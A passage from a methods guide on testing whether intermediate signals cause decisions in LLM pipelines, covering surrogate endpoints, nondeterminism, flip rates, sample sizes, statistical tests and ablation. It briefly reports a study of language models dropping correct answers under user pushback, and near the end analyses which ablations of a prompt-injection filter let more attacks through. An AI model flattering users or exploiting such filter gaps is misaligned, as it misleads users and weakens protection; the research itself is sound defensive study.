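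In both studies, the animals could do the task with much of LIP silenced. The studies reached different conclusions about whether LIP normally contributes, but the later one gives good reason to think that it does. An average over a long session can hide an effect that fades after the first hundred trials as the animal compensates. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt to disrupt a decision does not rule out a causal role for the silenced area. An operator can avoid this slow compensation in a pipeline by restoring it to the same state before every run.

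### When improving a sign does harm

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These beats predict sudden death, so it seemed reasonable that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to test whether they suppressed extra heartbeats. One of three drugs did so in 1,727 patients (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to continue the active drug or take a placebo. The deaths that followed therefore can't be attributed to patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress at the start.

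After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking the matching placebo (3.0%). The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). For deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests combined, the relative risk was 3.6. The investigators stopped the part of the trial testing these two drugs. In the final count, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

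Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves an intermediate signal that is positively associated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

The trial doesn't show that extra beats are harmless. It randomised the drugs, not the beats, and a drug can affect the heart in more than one way. Having fewer extra beats might have helped a little while the drug did more harm through another effect, or the beats might have been only a sign of a damaged heart. A drug may be a fat-handed intervention on the beats, meaning that it changes other things too, like the edit that changed both a score and its comment.

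### Prentice's criterion

In the year of the trial's first report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for such signs. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, usually because it is available sooner. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no treatment effect on the true outcome. He turned this into two main conditions. Prentice wrote them for rates of death or disease over time, but for a treatment X, a surrogate S and a yes-or-no outcome Y they come to:

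P(Y | S, X) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The first condition is that knowing the treatment doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome once the surrogate is known. The second is that the surrogate predicts the outcome. The first condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a cancer drug may shrink a tumour but kill the patient through its toxicity.

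Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol.

A pipeline's score can meet both conditions and still have no effect on the decision. In pipeline A, with the strength of the text as the treatment, decisions depend only on the score, so the score passes. Suppose an engineer then changes the pipeline so that the scorer sends its result to the decider through an internal channel, and the score field in the record holds only a copy. The logs of text, score and decision look the same as before, so the score still passes. But setting the field to 1 in every case leaves acceptance at 50%, because the decider never uses the field. The internal result causes both the recorded score and the decision.

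*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that Prentice's conditions leave out such common causes, and that conditioning on a surrogate is not the same as controlling it in an experiment. A score can also fail the criterion and still affect the decision, as in pipeline C, where the text affects the decision both directly and through the score.

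Medical statisticians now often ask for evidence from many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between using a sign to predict how individual patients will fare and using a treatment's effect on the sign to predict its effect on the outcome. It describes an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Patients whose cancer had disappeared from the tissue by surgery had less than half the hazard of a later relapse or similar event (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across the trials, treatments' effects on the disappearance rate explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on later events.

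Doctors may have contributed to this kind of mismatch. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose cancer has not disappeared, those patients may catch up with the others. A pipeline that sends low-scoring claims for a second search could produce a similar mismatch.

Agreement across trials is better evidence than agreement across patients, but it is still a form of prediction. Buyse and colleagues note that even a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the surrogate lies on the causal path. The correlation may also weaken over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the effect of treatment on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival across ten early trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments had become available to patients whose disease had progressed, the figure was 46%.

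### Choosing which signals to test

Prediction still helps an analyst decide where to intervene. A pipeline may produce dozens of intermediate signals, and testing each one takes many runs. The analyst can use the logs to rank the signals by how well they predict the decision, then test the best predictors first.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used readouts in this way. They studied cases in which a language model gets one plus or minus sign wrong in an otherwise correct long calculation. They first measured which layers pushed towards the sign that the model wrote, using 1,000 cases from five models and two kinds of problem. They then fixed the layers to test and the criteria for success before running the confirmatory interventions on 2,253 new cases. This order matters because a signal chosen for its strong results in one set of cases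 tends to look stronger there than it is.

The readouts were similar across all ten combinations of model and problem, with between 70% and 100% of the errors taking shape in the last quarter of the network. The effects of the interventions varied much more. Removing the "minus" signal at the chosen layers flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrongly written minus signs in the new cases, while a random change of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases across both batches. Phi-4's errors were the most concentrated in the last quarter, at 97% and 100% for the two kinds of problem, but its flip rates were the lowest, at about 4% for both. It wrote the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, so removing the signal at a few of them had little effect.

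The interventions also showed that the signal in Llama-3.3-70B stood for "minus", not for "error" as the readouts might have suggested. The edit that repaired wrong minus signs in one kind of problem also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged.

A shortlist based on prediction can miss signals that affect the decision. Suppose a pipeline has a field for whether the laboratory is accredited, and every claim in the log comes from an accredited laboratory. The field never varies, so it can't help predict the decision, but changing it to "no" might reverse every acceptance. An analyst should therefore add to the shortlist any signal that the decider receives and that hardly varies in the logs.

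## Baseline runs and the size of the experiment

An analyst with a shortlist of signals should run the unmodified pipeline several times before overwriting any signal. These baseline runs show whether the replicator's copy of the pipeline reproduces the result that the original team reported, and how often decisions change from run to run without any intervention.

Both jobs require comparing results case by case, because totals can hide changes in individual verdicts. If pipeline A handles the same 1,000 product claims twice, it accepts about 500 each time, but around 180 claims get a different verdict on the second run.

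### What to freeze and what to log

A replicator should hold fixed whatever they control and record the rest:

1. The model version at every stage. A provider can move a general name such as "latest" to a new model, so a dated version is safer. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time and, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), returns a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice such changes.
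2. The prompts, including the order of the documents in them and the rule that turns the model's answer into a verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, first let a model called Gemini 2.5 Pro give its verdicts in free text, and the software failed to read about 24% of them. The later runs forced a fixed format.
3. The tools and what they returned. A web search may find different pages next week, even if the search code is the same.
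4. The retrieval index, meaning the searchable store of documents, and the documents retrieved for each case.
5. The sampling settings, such as the random seed, the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how freely a model picks among likely next tokens. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, so the log should contain the setting that the provider applied, not the one the replicator asked for.
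6. The order of the cases, how many ran at once, and the serving software and hardware.

Baseline and edited runs should also alternate. If all the baseline runs take place on Monday and all the edited ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the edit.

### When the original number does not come back

Suppose the original team reported that pipeline A accepted 500 of 1,000 claims, and the replicator gets 485. With the same scores, the number of acceptances in one run has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 13.4, so a gap of 15 is unremarkable. A count of 440 would be more than four of these standard deviations below 500, so chance would be a poor explanation. Pipeline B has no randomness, so even one changed verdict means something differs between the two runs.

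The replicator can then look for the first stage whose output differs from the original records. A quick way to narrow the search is to feed the original scores to the new decider. If the number of acceptances returns to about 500, the fault is probably in the scorer or in something before it.

Sometimes nobody can eliminate the difference. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one was withdrawn during the study. A replicator in that position can still test whether the score affects decisions, but the test will be of a new pipeline. They should report both numbers and limit the claim to the version they ran. They shouldn't adjust settings until the total matches, because with enough attempts one will match by luck.

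### Why language models vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a language model always writes the token it considers most probable, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. In practice, it often doesn't. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), which starts with how computers add numbers.

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, summed it each time, and got 102 different totals.

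The calculations that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which piece of work a graphics processor finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave results identical to the last digit. The lab therefore argues that many engineers were mostly wrong to assume that the order of addition varies because the processor works on many pieces at once and adds each one as it finishes.

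The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time, does vary. Each processor core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum between several of them and combines the parts afterwards. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user cannot see or control.

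The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can change which one ranks higher. The model then writes a different word, and everything it writes afterwards builds on it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to *batch-invariant kernels*, low-level routines that always add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were the same.

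The fix slows inference. In the lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the serving software SGLang. SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature 0 if each request has its own seed. A replicator who runs an open model can use the fix and accept the slowdown, but one who uses a model through a provider usually can't and has to measure the variation instead.

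### How often verdicts flip

Most changes in an answer's wording do not change whether it is graded right or wrong. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3 4B, at temperature 0 on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. Restarting the unchanged system altered 24.56% of the texts but only 1.38% of the grades. Sending the same questions in a different order altered 29.00% of the texts and 1.72% of the grades. With batch-invariant kernels, no texts or grades changed.

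A verdict can still change from right to wrong. In one arithmetic problem, three restarts gave the correct answer, 26. Rane then switched on a feature that reuses earlier calculations and in theory doesn't affect the output. The new text matched the earlier text for the first 46% of its length, then added one extra word and ended with the answer 13.

Models used as judges, a role close to the decider's in a pipeline, vary more widely. Ayyagari had four of them compare pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.9% of verdicts on the benchmark Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval differed between reruns. Across the judges, the figure ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. All four ran on one cloud platform and Ayyagari didn't isolate the causes, so these rates reflect both the model and the service running it, and a replicator can't use them for another pipeline.

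Small differences between runs can grow more over a long task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of 500 software problems by coding agents, which work through a task in many steps. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably make the scores steadier. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

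The variation is also concentrated in a minority of cases. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's run five times, 15 of 32 scenarios passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed on some runs and failed on others. Rane found that 70% of the flips under supposedly harmless features occurred in the tenth of questions where the model's choices between tokens were closest. The average flip rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often any one case flips. A replicator who demonstrates an effect on a single striking example may have picked one that flips without any intervention.

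Published flip rates differ in what they measure. Ayyagari's and Rane's rates concern disagreement between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures the share of runs that depart from a case's most common verdict, and reports averages of 13.3% and 13.9% for two small OpenAI models at temperature 1. In pipeline A, one verdict in ten departs from the usual one for that score, so the flip rate is 10% by Yagubyan's definition and 18% if it measures how often two runs disagree.

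### Baseline disagreement in the three pipelines

The 18% comes from the decider. In pipeline A, it accepts a high-scoring claim with probability 0.9. Two runs disagree if the first accepts and the second rejects, or the reverse:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

A low-scoring claim gives the same figure. Two baseline runs of pipeline B never disagree, and two baseline runs of pipeline C disagree 9% of the time.

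This assumes that the scorer gives the same text the same score each time. If it made new, independent errors on each run, pipeline A would accept a strong text with probability 0.82, and two full runs would disagree 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 29.5% of the time. The baseline should therefore repeat the same stages as the experiment. If the experimenter will overwrite the score and rerun only the decider, 18% is the right comparison. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separates the stages by repeating an agent's whole task and then repeating only the judge's verdicts on stored attempts. Experiments that restore a saved state also need a placebo replay, because restoring the state may itself change decisions.

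Five baseline runs of a case contain ten pairs. If four runs accept and one rejects, four of those pairs disagree, so the estimated disagreement rate for that case is 40%. Averaging over cases gives the rate for the pipeline. Two runs provide only one pair per case, and the result can mislead. Pairs of Rane's three restarts differed on between 25 and 62 questions. When Rane treated each restart in turn as a modified system and compared it with the other two, one failed the test, although nothing about it had changed. The other two happened to agree unusually well, so the test allowed too little disagreement. Rane recommends at least three baseline runs, some with the cases in a different order, and Ayyagari recommends at least five for judges.

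### A flip rate is not an effect

It seems natural to reverse every score, count how many decisions differ from the record and call that the effect. In pipeline A, a claim that had a high score now has a low one. The recorded verdict was an acceptance with probability 0.9, and the new one is an acceptance with probability 0.1. They differ with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

So 82% of decisions differ from the record. Subtracting the baseline disagreement leaves 64 points. Neither figure equals the score's effect on the acceptance rate, which is 80 points.

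The reason is a piece of algebra. Let p₁ be the chance that a case is accepted with a high score, and p₀ the chance with a low score. The probability that two runs differ, one at each score, is

p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁) = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The part in square brackets is the average baseline disagreement at the two scores. The rest is the *square* of the effect, which is 0.8² = 0.64 in pipeline A.

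| Pipeline | Baseline disagreement | Disagreement after reversing S | Excess | Effect of S on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 82% | 64 points | 80 points |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| C | 9% | 41% | 32 points | 40 points |

Squaring makes small effects much smaller. If a score moved every case's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, the excess would be only 1 point, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

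Squaring also removes the sign. Suppose a higher score helps half the cases by 80 points and hurts the other half by 80. The excess is again 64 points, but the average effect is zero. Huang and Zhang (2026, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*) faced this problem when they tested how language models respond to a user who disagrees with them. A single flip rate counts both corrected errors and abandoned right answers. They compared each replay with a matched control that left out the user's objection, and used questions with known answers to tell the two kinds of change apart.

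A replicator should therefore report the change in the acceptance rate, with its direction, and the excess flip rate as a sign of changes that cancel out. To measure the change in acceptance, the replicator has to set all scores to 1 in one arm of the experiment and to 0 in the other. Reversing the scores would not work, because half would go up and half would go down, so pipeline A would accept 50% both before and after.

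### More cases or more repeats

Suppose the experimenter takes n cases and runs each one k times with the score set to 1 and k times with it set to 0. The estimated effect for each case is the share of runs that end in acceptance when the score is 1, minus the share when it is 0. The average over the n cases estimates the effect for the pipeline. The likely error in that average depends on two kinds of variation.

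One source of variance is chance within a case. If a verdict is an acceptance with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of k such verdicts has variance p(1 − p)/k. The variances of the two arms add up, so this source contributes w/k on average, where w is the mean of p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) over all cases.

The other is that the score may truly matter more in some cases than in others. Let t² be the variance of the true effects p₁ − p₀ across cases. Repeating a case doesn't reduce t², because running the water-filter claim more times gives no information about how the pipeline treats claims about mattresses.

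The variance of one case's estimated effect is the sum of the two, and averaging over n independently chosen cases divides it by n:

Variance of the estimated effect = (t² + w/k) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. In pipeline A, the effect is 0.8 in every case, so t² = 0, and w = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. With 60 cases and five runs per arm, the standard error is √(0.036/60), or about 0.024. In pipeline C, half of the cases have an effect of 0.8 and half have none, so t² = 0.16 and w = 0.09, and the standard error is √(0.178/60), or about 0.054. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so in a typical experiment it would run from 75 to 85 points for A and from 29 to 51 for C.

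| Cases | Runs per arm | Total runs | Standard error, A | Standard error, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| 60 | 5 | 600 | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| 60 | 20 | 2,400 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| 300 | 1 | 600 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 2,400 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

For A, only the total number of runs matters. For C, raising the repeats from 5 to 20 requires 1,800 extra runs and barely changes the standard error, which can't fall below 0.052 with 60 cases. Using the original 600 runs on 300 cases, with one run per case in each arm, nearly halves the standard error.

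The same formula gives a sample size. Suppose only one case in eight follows the score as in pipeline A and the rest ignore it, so the average effect is 10 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the effect should be about 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.036. With t² = 0.07 and w = 0.0225, one run per arm would take roughly 73 cases and 146 runs, while five runs per arm would take 59 cases but 590 runs.

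Two recent papers appear to disagree about how much repeated runs help. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each, under two prompts. They found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers usually helps a great deal.

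Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Zhou and colleagues studied one model's score, which varies because some problems are harder than others. Wang studied the difference between two models on the same problems, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of problem difficulty. Temperature also matters. Zhou's team used a low setting of 0.3, and Wang found that answers to the same question vary more at higher settings. Pipeline A is an extreme example of the effect of subtraction. Its chance of acceptance is 0.9 for some cases and 0.1 for others, so adding cases is the best way to improve an estimate of its ordinary acceptance rate. But the score has the same effect in every case, so subtraction removes the differences between cases when estimating that effect.

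An experimenter doesn't know t² and w beforehand, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per case, which is enough to estimate both. Repeats are also worth more when new cases are expensive. Their formula for the best number of repeats, adapted to a two-arm experiment, is k = √(w/t² × cost of a case / cost of one run in each arm). In pipeline C, five repeats would be about right if finding and checking a new claim cost as much as 45 such pairs of runs.

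### The case as the unit of analysis

With 60 cases, five runs per arm produce 600 verdicts, but these are not all independent. Pooling pipeline C's verdicts, 300 with a 70% acceptance rate and 300 with a 30% rate, would give a standard error of 0.037 for the difference instead of the correct 0.054. With 50 runs per arm, the pooled standard error would fall to 0.012, but the correct one would fall only to 0.052.

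Zhou and colleagues found that pooling made the intervals in their own data about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for conclusions about only those 99 problems. A replicator who cares only about a fixed set of cases can leave t² out of the formula, which gives a standard error of 0.017 for pipeline C. A conclusion about product claims in general requires the larger standard error, which includes t².

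Cases can depend on each other as well. If ten claims rely on the same laboratory report, they are closer to one case than to ten, and the analysis should treat them as a group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that when a study has only a handful of groups, the usual methods give standard errors that are too small.

### Four tests

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller explained why comparing two models question by question has more statistical power than comparing their averages. Wang gives an example with 164 programming questions and models that solve about half of them. For a significant result, the models need to differ by 11 points if the analyst ignores the pairing, by 8 points if the analyst uses it, and by 2 to 4 points if the analyst also averages over repeated answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language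 Models* (2026) reports Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

The *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for the effect. The analyst draws 60 cases at random from the 60 in the experiment, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each case keeps all its runs from both arms. The analyst computes the average effect, repeats the draw several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If cases form groups, the analyst draws whole groups.

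The bootstrap fails when every difference is zero, as in pipeline B, because the interval then has no width. As a rule of thumb, if none of n cases changes, the share of cases that would change could still be as high as about 3/n, or 5% for 60 cases. Claiming that the score has no effect large enough to matter requires an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

A *sign-flip permutation test* checks whether the average effect could have arisen by chance. If the score made no difference to any case, the labels "score 1" and "score 0" would be arbitrary, and each case's difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The analyst flips the signs at random many times, and the p-value is the share of these trials in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With six cases that all moved up, only 2 of the 64 possible sign patterns are as extreme, so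 p = 0.03. With five cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

This test is useful in small experiments because it doesn't need the bell-curve approximation behind "two standard errors". There is no agreed minimum number of questions for that approximation. Wang considers it adequate above about 100, while Bowyer and colleagues (2025) warn against it for fewer than a few hundred.

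*McNemar's test* suits an experiment with one run per arm. It uses only the cases whose verdict differs between the arms and compares how many differ in each direction. In pipeline A, about 49 of 60 claims would be accepted only with the high score and about one only with the low score. If the score had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would be practically impossible.

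McNemar's test detects only a net shift, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Rane tried a compressed format for the model's working memory, which turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong. Accuracy hardly moved, and the test gave p = 0.93, but the format flipped about twice as many grades as reordering the questions did. When each arm has several runs, the analyst shouldn't enter each run into McNemar's test as a separate pair. The bootstrap and the sign-flip test handle repeated runs properly because they use one difference per case.

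The last problem is that testing a whole shortlist makes false alarms more likely. If 20 signals have no effect and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, with independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Holm's method* gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient and is designed to keep the average share of false alarms among the reported effects below 5%.

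With five signals and p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300, one effect is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg, the most lenient of the three, makes sense for choosing which signals to test again. Holm is safer for a published claim that one score causes the decisions, and the count of tests has to include the signals that showed no effect.

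## Removing or freezing one signal

After measuring how much a pipeline's decisions vary between baseline runs, a replicator can remove a signal and look for changes beyond that variation. If the signal is a score, there are at least five ways to do this: switch off the scorer, leave the score field blank, fix it at one value, fill it with the average score, or fill it with scores drawn at random from other cases. Researchers call all five "ablation", but each also changes something besides the score, and they can give very different results on the same pipeline.

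### Deletion and constant substitution

Deletion removes the score and anything else the scorer wrote, such as a comment. It also triggers the rule for missing scores, which might reject the claim, accept it or pass it to an older scorer. The result therefore measures the combined effect of losing the scorer's output and applying this rule. This is useful to an operator who wants to know what would happen if the scorer failed.

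If pipeline B rejects whenever a score is missing, deleting the scores cuts acceptance from 50% to 0%, but fixing every score at 1 or at 0 leaves acceptance at 50%. Acceptance therefore depends on whether a score is present, not on its value. A replicator who only deleted the scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that their values affect the decision.

| What the replicator does | Acceptance, A | Acceptance, B | Acceptance, C |
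|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Deletes the scorer; a missing score means rejection | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deletes the scorer; a missing score means acceptance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixes every score at 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Fixes every score at 0 | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Deleting the score gives the same result for all three pipelines, so here it shows only how they handle missing scores. If pipeline B treated a missing score as a low one, deleting the score would change no verdicts.

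Researchers also switch off parts of language models in different ways. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares two models. Switching off a layer meant skipping it entirely in one model, but in the other it meant setting one of two parallel parts to zero while the rest kept running. The paper warns against comparing the sizes of the two effects as if the interventions were identical.

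Constant substitution keeps the routing, thresholds and message format unchanged, so it tests whether decisions depend on the score's value. The replicator should try both extremes, because testing only one can understate the score's effect. If 95% of the claims in pipeline A had high scores, for example, fixing every score at 1 would raise acceptance only from 86% to 90%, while fixing every score at 0 would cut it to 10%. The score's effect would be the 80-point difference between the two extremes. If neither constant changes the decisions, another route may be carrying the same information.

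### Blanks, averages and random draws

A blank keeps the message but removes the value, as in "Score: N/A". The decider still has to interpret the blank, and a language model might take it as a sign that the evidence was too poor to score. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies this problem, called missingness bias, in which placeholders push a model's predictions towards one answer. In the paper's example, a model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers black out irrelevant parts of the image, the model's answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

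Researchers measure the bias by comparing how often a model gives each answer on complete inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed. Sridhar and colleagues found that the severity of the bias was closely related to the share of the input removed. They reduced the bias by adding a simple correction to the model's outputs. In a replication, this correction could hide a real effect of the missing signal, because it learns to reproduce the answers the model gave on complete inputs.

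Replacing a signal with its average avoids leaving a blank, but the average may be just as odd an input. The average score in pipeline A is 0.5, which its scorer never outputs, and a decider with a cutoff of "0.5 or more" would treat it as high. Researchers who study the internals of language models still tend to consider averages less disruptive than zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that an average keeps the information the reference cases share, so it is less likely to put later parts of the model into unusual states. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages as a check. Using an average tests what the decider does when the signal describes only a typical case.

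With a random draw, each claim gets the score of another claim chosen at random, so every value is one the scorer actually produced. Half the scores are still high, so acceptance stays at 50% in all three pipelines and can't serve as the outcome. But the draw breaks the link between each claim's score and its text. The share of verdicts that match the strength of the text falls from 82% to 50% in pipeline A and from 91% to 75% in pipeline C, and stays at 100% in pipeline B. A random draw therefore tests how much the decisions depend on each claim having its own score.

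A random draw also produces many unusual combinations. The score normally contradicts the text in 10% of cases, but after a random draw it does so in half of them. The statisticians Hooker, Mentch and Zhou objected to a similar method in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) because, when two features usually go together, shuffling one gives the model combinations that were rare or absent in its training data, and the results can be seriously misleading. They recommend retraining the model after the shuffle. In a pipeline, however, a new decider trained without useful scores might learn to rely on the laboratory reports, which would show that the score is replaceable but not whether the old decider used it.

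Another remedy is to restrict the shuffling. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) tried this on a test case designed by Hooker and colleagues, and restricted shuffles gave lower importance values than unrestricted ones. Replacing a case's score with one from a matched case restricts the possible replacements in a similar way.

### One stage of a four-tier filter

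Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, compared deletion with substitution in BARBICAN, a working four-tier filter that blocks or allows requests to a language model's tools. Their own research group built the filter, so they could alter and record every stage, but they were also choosing which experiments to run on their own system. They used 25,000 prompts, half malicious and half benign, and first reproduced the filter's recorded results prompt by prompt.

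The earlier tiers settle the clear cases. Prompts that score between two thresholds go to a neural classifier, the arbitrator. In the control run, 7,453 prompts reached it, and 96.8% of them were malicious. The filter blocks every prompt the arbitrator classes as malicious, and it also blocks those classed as benign unless further rules permit their release. The arbitrator classed 1,342 prompts as benign, and the filter released only 12 of them.

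| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Deleted; its prompts count as allowed | 674 |
| Deleted; its prompts stay unresolved | 135 |
| Deleted; the filter's own fallback applies | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "malicious" | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "benign" | 140 |
| Fault repaired | 55 |
| Stronger classifier in its place | 16 |

The three deletions switch off the same stage, but their effects differ by up to a factor of 56. When the stage's prompts were counted as allowed, a later check still blocked 6,767 of them. The other 686 got through, 674 more than in the control run. The filter's own fallback treats prompts as malicious when the arbitrator is unavailable, so a deletion that triggers this fallback has the same effect as fixing the verdict at "malicious".

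Fixing the verdict at "malicious" improved the filter slightly, because it blocked the 12 prompts the arbitrator had released, all of them attacks. Fixing it at "benign" let through another 140 attacks. The arbitrator's verdict could change the outcome for only these 152 prompts, about 0.6% of the total.

Correcting a wrong setting that had garbled the arbitrator's input improved the arbitrator but barely changed how many attacks the whole filter caught. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured the arbitrator's quality by the chance that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the prompts that reached the arbitrator, the correction raised this figure from 0.37 to 0.79, but the share of attacks caught by the whole filter fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%. The repaired arbitrator gave about twice as many benign verdicts, and 93%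 of them were wrong because nearly every prompt that reached it was malicious.

The researchers then replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, an independent classifier that scored 0.92 on the same measure. It correctly classified 202 prompts as benign, but the filter still blocked all of them. When they instead put Prompt Guard 2 in an earlier tier, where it helped determine which prompts went to the arbitrator, it changed 1,015 decisions and improved the filter.

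### What a routed stage can change

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş explain these results with a bound. Let R be the set of inputs that earlier tiers route to a stage, and let Q be the inputs in R that a benign verdict would release. The filter blocks every other input in R whatever the verdict. Replacing one version of the stage with another can therefore change decisions only on inputs in Q, so the number of changed decisions is at most the size of Q.

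The stage can improve on a constant verdict of "malicious" only by releasing benign inputs, so even a perfect classifier can gain at most one correct decision for each benign input in Q. In the filter, none of the 152 inputs in Q was benign, so no classifier could have done better than the constant verdict. Looking only at the 237 benign prompts that reached the arbitrator would have suggested more room for improvement.

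A product-claims pipeline could have the same structure. Suppose it rejects most weak claims early and sends 100 doubtful ones to a scorer. It accepts a doubtful claim only if the score is high and the laboratory is accredited. Only 15 of the 100 claims have an accredited laboratory, and four of those 15 have strong texts. The scorer can therefore change at most 15 decisions. Compared with giving every claim a low score, even a perfectly accurate scorer can add at most four correct decisions.

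The bound depends on three assumptions. The release rules must use only the verdict and not, for example, the arbitrator's confidence in it. Decisions on inputs outside R must not depend on the stage. The pipeline must not carry information from one input to the next in a way that affects routing.

A change elsewhere in the pipeline can raise or lower the bound. In an older version of the filter, Q contained 4,735 prompts, 3,309 of them benign, and the same wrong setting raised the share of benign prompts blocked from 43% to 65%. After the developers cleaned the filter's memory of stored patterns, Q contained no benign prompts, and the wrong setting barely changed the overall results.

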